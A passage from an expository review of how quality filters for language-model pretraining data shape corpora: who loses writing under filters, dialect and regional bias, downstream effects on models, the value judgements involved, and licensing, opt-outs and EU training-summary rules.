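Arabic has less text, so the team had to repeat the top 10 per cent ten times and the top 20 per cent five times to fill the training budget. Keeping more than half of the pages worked better than repeating the top pages that often. None of the four test languages has very little text, and a language that was rare in XLM-RoBERTa's training data might gain much less from a shared classifier.

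### Too little text to discard

For languages with little text available, even removing text in the wrong language can leave too little. Kreutzer and colleagues applied a stronger language classifier to one of the translation collections. The share of sentences in the right language rose from 8 to 80 per cent for Lingala and from 2 to 33 per cent for Oromo. But the filter reduced each set from about 22,000 sentences to 3,000 for Lingala and 1,000 for Oromo, probably too few to train a useful model.

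FineWeb2 has at least 10,000 documents for only 203 of its 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70 per cent of the combinations, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A quality filter can do little to improve such a corpus, because the text is already edited and a stricter threshold would only make a narrow collection smaller. A model trained on it may learn to write scripture and encyclopedia entries, but has little chance to learn how people talk about everyday things.

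Some developers generate the missing text instead. *BhashaKritika* (Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 540 billion tokens in ten Indian languages. Language models wrote most of it from web documents, descriptions of imaginary people and solved mathematics problems, and the team translated the rest from English. Checks for language, repetition, perplexity and overall quality removed only about 3 per cent of the text. That low figure is weak evidence of quality, because the models used to check perplexity and overall quality were trained partly on the team's own generated text.

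A model with 1 billion parameters trained on this material performed nearly as well as one trained on real text. But the method needs a language model that can already write the language, which rules out most of the languages in FineWeb2. Even for Kannada, which has tens of millions of speakers, the team compared three models and chose not to have any of them write directly in the language. Instead, they had one write in English and translated the result.

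## Whose writing the filters keep and remove

A filter can keep far more of some people's writing than of others', even when they write in the same language. This difference is hard to measure because few web pages identify their writers, so researchers have studied text from known places, pages where site owners describe themselves, and text in which a program detects a dialect. These audits compare groups of writers, whereas Stranisci and colleagues tested sentences that mention a group, regardless of who wrote them.

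### School newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues wanted one kind of writing from many places, so they collected articles from US high school newspapers whose websites use the same template. The collection has 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools, published between 2010 and 2019. They used each school's ZIP code to match its articles with census data about the area.

They scored every article with their copy of GPT-3's filter. The filter's reference text contains a lot of professional news, partly because it includes OpenWebText, a recreation of WebText in which the BBC, the *Guardian* and the *New York Times* are among the sites with the most documents. School articles generally scored lower than professional news.

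To find out what the filter responds to, the team used regression, which estimates the effect of one feature while holding the other measured features constant. These are some of the effects for 10,000 opinion pieces, on a scale from 0 to 100. The topics are compared with food and restaurants:

| Feature of the article | Effect on score (points) |
|---|---|
| About Trump and the presidential election | +35 |
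| About sport | +25 |
| About music | +11 |
| About Christmas, clothes and holidays | −6 |
| Twice as long | +9 |
| Uses words such as "I", "we" or "you" | −5 |

GPT-3's random cut-off would keep an article that scores 65 about eight times as often as one that scores 30.

The team then averaged the scores for each school and compared 968 schools, filling in some missing figures with the median for the area:

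| Feature of the school or its area | Effect on average score (points) |
|---|---|
| Entirely rural county instead of entirely urban | −6.9 |
| 10 percentage points more adults with a degree | +0.6 |
| Home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public school instead of private | +1.5 |

Gururangan and colleagues call the individual effects relatively modest, but the effects add up. Suppose one public school has 2,000 students in a fully urban county, where 60 per cent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Another has 250 students in a fully rural county, where 20 per cent have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. The regression predicts a gap of about 14 points. GPT-3's rule would keep an article that scored 36 about twice as often as one that scored 22.

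Together, the features explain only 14 per cent of the variance in schools' average scores. It is also unclear which features matter, because wealth, education, city life and voting habits tend to go together in the United States. When the team added the Republican share of the 2016 vote, that share had a strong negative association with the score, and home values and rural location were no longer significant. When they added students' race instead, the share of Black students had no significant association with the score, and home values were again not significant.

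The comparison of schools also doesn't account for the articles' topics. Students in wealthy suburbs might score higher partly because they write more about elections and less about Christmas. Their writing would still be more likely to enter the corpus, but because of its subject rather than its style. The sample includes only schools that used this template and kept an online archive, and teachers probably edited some of the articles.

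### Essays and prize-winning books

The filter's scores agree poorly with other judgements of writing, which suggests that the filter does not measure quality in a general sense. As described earlier, the scores did not separate reliable news from unreliable news. Gururangan and colleagues also ran the filter on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for people with other first languages. The correlation between the filter's scores and the examiners' grades was very weak, at 0.12.

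The exam question affected the filter's scores far more than the grade did. Essays on whether it is best to travel in a group scored about 69 points lower than essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are. Essays with high and low grades differed by only about 7.5 points. The travel question tends to draw out personal experiences, which may partly explain the lower scores, since the filter also scored opinion pieces in the first or second person lower.

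The team also scored books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. Poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction and novels, and even lower than fan fiction. Some of the prize-winning books came from the same collection as the filter's positive examples, so the filter may have trained on a few of them. But the result fits how the filter works, because verse and dialogue look unlike most of its reference text.

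### Ten million websites

School newspapers cover one kind of writer and one filter. *AboutMe* covers far more of both, using 10.3 million websites that have a page about their owner. The team identified each site's topic from this page and, where possible, its country and the owner's occupation or other social role. They then ran ten filters on another page from the same site:

- four classifiers whose reference text was GPT-3's mix, pages linked from Reddit, pages cited by Wikipedia, or Wikipedia itself
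- perplexity under a Wikipedia model, as in CCNet
- Gopher's surface rules
- four programs that detect English

For most of the filters that give a score, the team tried keeping only the top 10 per cent of pages and, separately, removing only the bottom 10 per cent. If a filter treated every group alike, it would keep 10 per cent of each group's pages in one test and remove 10 per cent in the other. The table shows some of the roles furthest from that figure:

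| Filter | Share kept in the top 10% | Share removed in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's mix | correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
| Reddit links | game developers 43%, data scientists 35% | home inspectors 31%, realtors 26% |
| Wikipedia's sources | correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
| Wikipedia | sopranos 33%, conductors 32% | wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |
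| Wikipedia perplexity | law clerks 30%, litigators 26% | jewellery designers 17%, lighting designers 16% |

The results follow the reference text closely. Reddit has many users who like games and software, and Wikipedia has many articles about classical musicians. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also tended to score lower on all five filters, but the relationship was weak.

Topic generally affected the quality classifiers' scores more than region or whether the site belonged to a person or an organisation. Gopher's rules, which don't use reference text, removed 47 per cent of the pages from women's fashion sites but 19 per cent of those from legal sites. Many of the low-scoring fashion pages listed products, and their original content may have been mostly pictures. Removing them may do a language model little harm, and removing a quilter's account of her work would be a different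 kind of loss, but the audit counts both in the same way.

Every filter favoured individuals over organisations overall, although the team had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for editing. Gopher's rules removed 28.3 per cent of organisations' pages and 25.9 per cent of individuals'. Organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive. Nearly all the filters still favoured individuals when the team compared sites on the same topic. Individuals who write in dialect may lose this slight advantage.

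#### English from outside the English-speaking world

Several filters gave low scores to English pages from Asia. CLD2, the program that *The Pile* used to detect English, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. This is partly because 29 per cent of the Eastern Asian sites were about equipment and product quality, a low-scoring topic. But after controlling for topic and page length, all four language-detection programs gave Asian sites the lowest scores of any continent.

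The team read the paragraphs that the programs had not recognised as English and found two apparent causes. Some paragraphs were in English but full of local names, which the programs misclassified as another language. Others were in another language, because the page mixed languages or included a translation. A bilingual page can therefore lose its English text because it also contains another language. The team found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its gross domestic product, so the pattern isn't simply a divide between rich and poor countries.

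#### How much the filters agree

The four language identification programs ranked topics in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.87. The quality filters' rankings were less similar, even when the filters shared a reference text. For example, the correlation between the Wikipedia classifier and Wikipedia perplexity was only 0.38. Wikipedia perplexity correlated much more strongly (0.86) with fastText's English scores, so it seems to have worked partly as a second test for ordinary English prose.

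This disagreement means that no group necessarily loses its writing under every quality filter, but it also makes the combined effect of a pipeline hard to predict. *AboutMe* tested each filter alone, while developers use several in a row, and a group that loses a little writing at every stage could lose a lot by the end. The sample excludes sites without an "about" page. It also excludes pages that fastText had already rated as unlikely to be English, so it probably understates the losses from language identification.

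### Ratings on the same websites

Wettig and colleagues used the same websites to audit QuRating, their method based on a language model's comparisons of pages. For each of the four qualities, they drew 10 per cent of the pages at random, giving pages with higher ratings a better chance of being picked.

Sampling by required expertise kept 22 per cent of the pages by postdoctoral fellows, but only 6 per cent of those by people who called themselves "mommy". Sampling by facts and trivia kept 6 per cent of manicurists' pages, and sampling by writing style kept only 8 per cent of YouTubers' pages. Sampling by educational value kept a larger share of pages by pathologists and classroom teachers than of those by bands and DJs. Retention varied less between world regions, from 8 to 13 per cent.

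A developer who selects for expertise will also keep less writing by people in roles that women have traditionally held, whether or not anyone intended it. The ratings may still be correct, since a page about manicures may well require less prior knowledge than one about geology.

Overall, the retention rates were slightly more balanced than those in *AboutMe*. The random draw may explain much of this, because the imbalances became far larger when the team kept only the highest-rated pages. The rating model also tended to rate English Wikipedia articles higher than those in other languages, although GPT-3.5 had been instructed to ignore the language when making the original comparisons.

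### African American Language

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, looked for a variety of English instead of a kind of author. African American Language, also called African American English, has its own consistent grammar. "He be driving", for example, means that he drives regularly. The team ran a dialect classifier on 12 corpora, and on FineWeb-Edu as a baseline. These are some of the results:

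| Corpus | Documents labelled African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, lightly filtered | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 without its word list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM | 0.01% |
| RedPajama, a reproduction of LLaMA's corpus | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

Low shares alone don't show that filters are responsible, because people may publish little text in the dialect on the open web. Comparing a corpus before and after filtering is more informative. C4's word list removed 37 per cent of the documents with this label but only 8 per cent of all documents. Filtering FineWeb to produce FineWeb-Edu cut the dialect's share to about a thirtieth of what it had been.

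However, the classifier was often wrong. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 labelled texts from C4. They found features of the dialect in 45 per cent of the texts the classifier had given a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23 per cent of those above 0.9. A working classifier should be right more often when it gives a higher probability. Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms and the names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

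Weighted by the number of documents in each band, these results suggest that about 42 per cent of the labelled C4 documents really contained the dialect. The true share in C4 could therefore be less than half of 0.07 per cent, unless the classifier also missed many documents, which it may well have done because it was developed on tweets. Part of the fall from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu may also come from filtering out keyword lists, as a quality filter is supposed to do.

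The annotators thought that 51 per cent of the C4 texts with genuine features of the dialect were probably not written by its speakers. These texts included advertisements by companies imitating the dialect on social media. About 12 per cent of the labelled documents in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. A model that learned the dialect from this material would poorly reflect how most of its speakers talk.

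#### Sixteen filters

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 filters on equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 documents labelled as African American Language and as mainstream white English. Thirteen gave the African American Language documents lower scores on average. These included programs that detect English or toxicity as well as quality filters.

The direction of the bias is consistent, but its size is uncertain. The test used only documents given a probability of at least 0.8 of being African American Language, and in C4 the annotators found the dialect in just 30 per cent of such texts. The test was therefore probably partly comparing lists of names with ordinary prose. This might also explain why two of the three filters that did not favour mainstream English used Wikipedia as their reference text, since Wikipedia contains many musicians' names. The documents labelled as African American Language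 were also about a third shorter, which may have lowered their scores, because *AboutMe* found that nearly all model-based filters score longer pages higher.

A second test used speech transcripts, tweets and hip-hop lyrics, whose origins were better known. Most filters scored the transcripts highest, and 12 of the 16 scored tweets above lyrics. So the kind of text affects the score even within the dialect. The test had no matching transcripts or tweets in mainstream English, so it can't measure the effect of dialect alone. The high scores for transcripts make little practical difference, because few such transcripts are online.

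### From removed text to trained models

These audits show that filters change whose writing enters a corpus, but none tested how the missing writing affects a model. Wettig and colleagues wrote in their 2024 audit that the effect on trained models was not yet well documented. One reason is the cost of training. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) points out that developers often can't afford to train a new model for every version of the corpus.

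Filtering out a kind of writing should make a model worse at predicting it, as happened with Reddit posts after FineWeb-Edu's educational filter. But predicting a post is a different ability from understanding it, and the result isn't broken down by groups of Reddit users.

#### Stereotypes

The most direct test of a filter's social effects is *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026), which measured stereotypes in the 25 models with 1 billion parameters from *DataDecide*. These models differ only in their training text. The study's benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, consist of paired sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50 means no overall preference.

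The table shows how scores changed when the training text included only the top 10 per cent of documents by a copy of DCLM's classifier:

| Starting corpus | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb with other Common Crawl text | +3.70 | +2.00 |
| DCLM's corpus, already filtered once | −1.85 | +1.00 |

Yahia and colleagues conclude that the effect of a filter depends on the corpus. Chance could also explain much of it. They measured random variation in a separate set of ten models with 410 million parameters, which differed only in their random seeds. The standard deviation was 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. The difference between two independent runs varies more than either run does:

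$$\sigma_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{2} \times 1.21 \approx 1.7$$

The increase of 3.70 is about twice this figure, and the decrease of 1.85 about equals it. With so many corpora and types of bias to compare, a few differences of this size would be likely even if the filter had no effect. Random variation may also differ in the larger models.

The same study gives better evidence that stereotypes come from pretraining text in general. Models were more likely to prefer a stereotype if its words occurred together more often in their corpus, after allowing for word frequency and sentence length. In the 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, this preference formed mostly in the first 7 per cent of pretraining and changed little in later stages. A filter that changes which words occur together could therefore have a lasting effect on stereotypes. Removing a group's writing might strengthen them by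 removing accurate descriptions of its members, or weaken them by removing insults that other people wrote on the same pages.

#### Knowledge of cultures

Models also seem to reproduce more details about cultures that their training text mentions often. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) examined what a model wrote about food and clothing in 110 cultures. The model produced more memorized, culture-specific items for cultures that were common in the pretraining text, and none for some rare ones. This is a correlation, because the study did not vary the corpus.

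Even in corpora that cover many languages, the amount of text varies widely by region. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), which labels pages in FineWeb and FineWeb2 by region and cultural topic, found more than hundredfold differences between regions. These figures describe the corpora after filtering, so they reflect both how much people publish online and how much the filters remove.

*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) comes closer to testing a filter's effect. The researchers adapted FineWeb-Edu's classifier to many languages and trained models on the pages it selected. They also made a version of the classifier trained only on English examples. At 1 billion parameters, models trained on either version's selection did about equally well on tests of cultural knowledge. At 8 billion, the model trained on the English-only classifier's selection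 did worse on one of those tests, CulturalBench.

The adapted classifier used the same idea of educational value but showed no such disadvantage, so the examples used to train a classifier may matter as much as the rubric. This evidence comes from only one benchmark, but it suggests that testing only small models could miss such effects, because these models may contain too little knowledge of any culture to show a difference.

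#### Dialect in current models

Current models still handle African American English less well than standard American English. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested models from four families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on the same reasoning problems in both varieties. Every family did worse on the African American English versions. This isn't simply because the models fail to recognise the meaning. In a separate test, an embedding model gave tweets and their standard English rewrites an average similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts.

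Quality filters are only one of several possible causes of the gap. Another is the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, which splits African American English into slightly more pieces per word. Yang tested this explanation by giving nine models the problems one character at a time. The gap grew in five models and shrank in four, so the tokenizer can't be the whole cause.

Yang also compared the gradients that different texts produce in base models, which have had no further training after pretraining. The gradients from the two versions of the same problem were less similar than those from two unrelated texts in standard English. A shortage of the dialect in the pretraining data could produce this result. But the models came from different companies that used different corpora, and the study did not vary the filter, so it can't show how much filtering contributed to any shortage.

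Later training adds another bias. Developers often use a reward model, which scores possible answers, to teach a language model which ones people prefer. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models were 4 per cent less accurate at matching human preferences on African American Language than on mainstream white English. The reward models also often gave the dialect lower scores and favoured replies in mainstream English even when the user had written in the dialect. A language model could learn to avoid the dialect at this stage even if its pretraining corpus had included plenty of it.

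*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters similarly favoured standard English continuations of text in the dialect, especially after constructions such as "ain't nobody". Steering the models' internal activity reduced this preference without further training, which suggests that they had already learned something of the dialect but tended not to use it. Even if only 0.01 per cent of DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens were in the dialect, that would be 380 million tokens.

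#### The missing experiment

Researchers could measure how a quality filter affects speakers of a dialect by training two models on the same amount of text from the same pool. They would filter the pool as usual for one model and filter each dialect separately for the other, so that every dialect kept its original share of the corpus. They would then compare the models on paired problems like Yang's, before any training with a reward model, and repeat the runs with several random seeds.

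*Rewriting History* (2025) describes a general method of this kind, in which researchers edit pretraining text, retrain on it and measure the change in the model's behaviour, including gender bias. To study dialect this way, they would need a better classifier than the one in *Data Caricatures*, because the text it added to the second model's training data might mostly be lists of rappers' names.

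## Value judgements in choosing a corpus

Audits can show whose writing a filter removes. They can't settle whether a developer should accept the loss, and Gururangan and colleagues argue that nobody who builds a corpus can avoid that decision. Their argument has four steps:

1. Developers have to select text, because nobody can collect a random sample of everything people write.
2. Every standard of good text favours some ways of writing over others.
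3. Therefore no corpus is neutral, and none is truly general-purpose.
4. Therefore developers should give reasons for what they include and leave out.

The first step is hard to dispute, because even a developer who kept all of Common Crawl would leave out most letters, text messages and conversations.

The evidence for the second step includes the school-newspaper audit and some facts about the people behind the reference text. Votes on Reddit selected the pages in WebText, and 71 per cent of Reddit users in 2016 were men. Seven of the ten people mentioned most often in English Wikipedia are US presidents. Gururangan and colleagues are just as critical of the standards they compared the filter with, noting that 84 per cent of Pulitzer Prizes between 1918 and 2016 went to white authors and 84 per cent went to men. Still, "every standard" is too strong. Hardly anyone writes like a cookie notice,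 so a rule that deletes such notices disadvantages almost no one.

The third step depends on what "general-purpose" means. A corpus can serve many purposes without being neutral, and the argument rules out only neutrality. The fourth step needs the further premise that a choice favouring some people's writing must be justified. Gururangan and colleagues would accept modest justifications, such as that a source was easy to obtain or raised benchmark scores, as long as the developer states them openly.

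### Language ideology

The term "language ideology" comes from sociolinguistics, the study of how language varies between social groups. Gururangan and colleagues, following Craft and colleagues (2020), define it as common, often unspoken beliefs about language that justify its social use and structure. "Ideology" here doesn't imply a political programme or bad intentions.

Some people believe that standard English is clearer or more correct than dialect. But "nowt" means the same as "nothing", and Yorkshire dialect has its own regular grammar. People prefer "nothing" in formal writing because schools, publishers and employers use it. Those who mistake this convention for a fact about clarity may feel justified in treating dialect speakers as careless or less intelligent. Sociolinguists have described a similar stigma against people who speak English as a second language.

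Software can reflect the same belief even if nobody states it. Text normalisation programs, for example, replace unusual spellings with standard ones before other programs process the text. Changing "nowt" to "nothing" keeps the literal meaning but removes a clue to where the writer comes from.

The concept helps explain how a filter can favour some groups without anyone intending it, but it doesn't show that the filter is wrong for its purpose. A developer whose model will draft contracts has a good reason to prefer formal standard English. Gururangan and colleagues agree that the right standard depends on the goal.

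### Useful for what?

A developer might reply that taste is unnecessary, because the performance of trained models shows which text works. Xu and colleagues give a precise version of this reply in their October 2026 survey, where they define quality as usefulness in training. They treat data selection as a way to use a training budget so that the finished model does as well as possible on a stated objective, usually a low loss on some target text. On this view, a developer needs no opinion about whether dialect is correct.

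This is a good reply to anyone who defends a filter only because its selections look well written. But the definition starts from an objective, and someone has to choose it. The survey itself points out, in its discussion of later training, that different objectives can rank the same data differently. Two of the objectives it compares are

$$J_{\text{average}} = \sum_g \rho_g L_g \qquad \text{and} \qquad J_{\text{worst}} = \max_g L_g$$

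where $L_g$ is the model's loss on text from group $g$ and $\rho_g$ is the weight of that group. Suppose that 90 per cent of a model's users write standard English and 10 per cent write Yorkshire dialect, and that two corpora give these invented losses:

| | Standard English | Yorkshire dialect | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.20 | 4.0 |
| Corpus B | 2.1 | 3.3 | 2.22 | 3.3 |

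Corpus A is better on average, but corpus B is better for dialect writers, the group for whom the model performs worst. If dialect writers made up more than 12.5 per cent of users, B would be better on both measures. Choosing which measure to use is a value judgement that the developer cannot settle with more training runs.

The objective is fairly obvious for a model with a single task. Albalak and colleagues note that it is much less defined for a general-purpose model, and in practice developers usually rely on benchmarks to define it.

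Much of the dispute is still empirical. Experiments can measure how much dialect a filter removes, whether removing it makes a model worse for people who write in the dialect, and how much keeping it worsens the model for other users. The results might make the value judgement unnecessary. If corpus B also had the lower loss on standard English, nobody would have a reason to choose A. When a corpus helps one group and harms another, measurements can show only how large the effects are, and the developer has to decide how much each group counts.

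### Five criteria in one definition

Criteria can also conflict within a single definition. *Data Darwinism Part II: AI can Autonomously Evolve Pretraining Data Curation* (Mi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called DataEvolve, which uses the definition mentioned earlier, that good text is natural, informative, accurate, clean and safe. One language model looks for faults in sample documents, guided by this definition. A second writes cleaning instructions, a third applies them, and a fourth scores the results and explains what went wrong. The second model then revises the instructions, and the cycle runs 30 times for each category of text.

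Here are two invented documents about the same bus route. The first is a forum post:

> Never trust t'timetable for the 18. I timed 33 of 'em on Fridays and 11 were late. Ring Dave Sykes at the depot on 07700 900142 and tell him he's a useless lump. REPLY | REPORT | SHARE

The second is from the bus company's website:

> Route 18 offers punctual, comfortable travel for the whole community. On Fridays, 97 per cent of our buses run on time.

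Suppose that the count in the post is right, the company's figure is false, and a language model wrote the company's page.

| Criterion in DataEvolve's definition | Forum post | Company page |
|---|---|---|
| Natural: authentic human language | yes | no |
| Informative: meaningful content, not filler | yes | yes |
| Accurate: factually sound | yes | no |
| Clean: no leftover code, metadata or other noise | no | yes |
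| Safe: little abuse or personal information | no | yes |

A forum post and a company page might each meet three of the criteria in a definition of quality, with only the post meeting the accuracy criterion and only the page meeting the safety criterion. If accuracy counts double, the post scores four points to the page's three, and if safety counts double, the page scores higher by the same margin. The definition doesn't include weights, so ranking the two documents requires a judgement about which criterion matters more.

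Editing can remove some of the conflict. DataEvolve mostly cleans documents instead of discarding them, so it could delete the buttons and the phone number but keep the bus times. It couldn't correct the company's figure without knowing the real one. A cleaning program might also change *t'timetable* to *the timetable*, which would make the post less natural.

Other rubrics do set priorities. The general rubric by Busa-Fekete and colleagues gives language 40 per cent of the score, knowledge 40 per cent, and safety and reliability together 20 per cent. It defines good language partly by correct grammar and spelling, so the forum post could lose more points for its dialect than the company page loses for its false figure. *ReScraper* (2026), which presents a method for extracting and cleaning web pages, uses a rubric with different priorities. Under this rubric, short or informal text is worth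 keeping if it is informative and coherent, and the judge must not prefer a text because it reads smoothly.

Such priorities can improve results on some benchmarks and worsen them on others. Mi and colleagues applied DataEvolve to academic web text and trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of either the original or the cleaned version. Cleaning raised the average score over 18 benchmarks from 40.2 to 44.1. Accuracy on MMLU's exam questions rose by 18.6 points, but accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests everyday situations, fell by 3.1. Mi and colleagues suspect that cleaning removed colloquial language, which would mean that "clean" and "natural" directly conflict here.

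They did not test that explanation. The gain also calls for some caution because four benchmarks account for nearly nine tenths of it, and on all four the model trained on the original text scored close to chance. Cleaner text may have helped the model with multiple-choice questions as well as teaching it more facts. Even so, a developer would clean the corpus if they judged it by MMLU but not if they judged it by HellaSwag.

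### Permission

A page can be useful, accurate and well written even if its author doesn't want models trained on it. Some developers therefore also filter by permission, either including only openly licensed text or excluding sites that have opted out.

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) built *The Common Pile v0.1* from 8 terabytes of text that is in the public domain or has a licence allowing anyone to use, change and share it for any purpose. The 30 sources include research papers, government documents, old books, code and patents. The team also filtered the text for quality and toxicity.

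To measure how restricting a corpus to openly licensed text affects performance, Kandpal and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The model trained on FineWeb, which has no licence restriction, did best on most benchmarks. The openly licensed text gave the best results on MMLU and ARC, which test academic and scientific knowledge, but clearly worse results on HellaSwag and two other tests of common sense. They think the corpus may lack relevant text, since it has few personal blogs and little about hobbies or sport.

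Licences may not account for the whole gap. A significant part of the openly licensed mixture was program code, which none of these benchmarks test. At a larger scale, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens beat older models with similar budgets on more than half of the benchmarks. But the supply of open text is limited. To extend training to 2 trillion tokens, the team used some sources up to 16 times.

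A licence filter also changes whose writing enters the corpus. Scientists and governments often publish under open licences, while most bloggers never think about licences. The Common Pile would probably leave out a small personal blog even if it had an open licence. A licence notice on a web page may cover only a photograph, so the team checked sites by hand, and they checked only the 1,000 sites with the most text.

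People also disagree about which licences are open enough. Kandpal and colleagues accept "share-alike" licences, which require adapted versions to carry the same terms. Another corpus, KL3M, excludes text under these licences and as a result consists almost entirely of government documents.

#### Opt-outs

*Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss model family whose developers started from FineWeb and FineWeb2 and removed sites that block popular AI crawlers through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages they may visit. They also applied current opt-outs to old crawls, so an owner who objects today can keep out earlier copies of a page. The filtering removed more tokens from the English text than from the other languages.

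How much data a developer gives up by respecting opt-outs depends partly on how they treat sites whose wishes they don't know. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) gives figures for MINT-1T, a collection of images and text. Excluding only sites with a known opt-out removes about 2 per cent of the collection, while keeping only sites for which the team had a robots.txt record would have removed about 96 per cent.

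These figures measure how much data is lost, but not how the loss affects a model's performance. To measure that, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the excluded pages and one without. The share of sites that opt out is a poor guide to how much text is lost, because a few sites hold much of it. In OpenWebText, 1 per cent of sites supply 75 per cent of the documents.

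An opt-out may not reflect what the writer wants either. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) found opt-outs on 1.3 per cent of 3.4 million websites in several European countries' domains. The rate ranged from 0.7 per cent in Germany's domain to 3.8 per cent in the Czech Republic's, where most opt-outs used a newer signal called Content Signals. The paper's subtitle indicates that platform defaults can influence these figures, so some site owners may never have made a choice.

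Only 18 to 53 per cent of the sites that opted out by blocking AI crawlers, depending on the domain, also blocked Common Crawl's crawler. A developer who takes text from Common Crawl therefore has to check for other opt-outs separately, as the Apertus team did.

### Making the choices visible

Even if a corpus can't be neutral, its developers can publish the choices behind it. They can do this in a datasheet, which describes what a dataset contains and how they collected it. Gururangan and colleagues published one for their school newspaper articles but withheld the articles, partly because many of the writers were minors. A datasheet can explain the purpose of a filter and the reasons for its threshold, but readers can't tell from it which pages the filter removed or what a different threshold would have removed.

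A developer can publish quality scores with a corpus and leave most of the filtering to others. RedPajama-V2 includes scores such as perplexity under a Wikipedia model and the statistics used in Gopher's rules. Essential-Web has labels for subject, document type and quality, among others, and Mi and colleagues used its labelling model to select academic pages. Users can set their own cut-offs and count what each one removes. Even these corpora are not the whole web, though, and Essential-Web had already been filtered with some surface rules. The scores also reflect the standards of whoever designed them, even before anyone uses them to remove text.

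Developers can also state how much of the corpus each subject or source should supply, as with the topics and formats in *Organize the Web*. Others can then dispute proportions that would otherwise be a hidden effect of filtering. Kandpal and colleagues published their mix, and explained that they had simply assumed their smaller sources were good and repeated them about six times. But a mix doesn't show which pages the developer chose within each subject, so a 5 per cent share for politics could come from one newspaper or from ten thousand blogs.

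#### The EU's training summaries

The European Union's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Providers must name the large public datasets they used, describe the text they scraped, and list the top 10 per cent of the website domains it came from, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer. Providers must also explain how they respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

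The summary reveals much less about quality filters. Providers give the amount of text only within one of three broad ranges, and they don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources. The notice treats "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" as confidential. The general information in the template covers the data after pre-processing (European Commission, 2025), so a provider need not describe the text it discarded. In its *AIA transparency template blueprint v.2.0* (2024), the civil-society group Open Future had called for details of filtering methods and of how developers choose cut-offs.

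Early compliance was poor. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Apertus received the highest grades, but the grades measure how well a provider completed the template, so a summary could earn top marks without mentioning a quality threshold.

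That search took place before the EU's AI Office could enforce the rule. Since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that publishes no summary risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

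The retired bus driver would learn little from a summary. His own small site would probably fall outside the top 10 per cent, and if he posted on a large blogging platform, the summary might list only the platform's name. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular site and used it for training. If a provider said no, he still wouldn't know whether a filter had rejected his post or a crawler had never found it.
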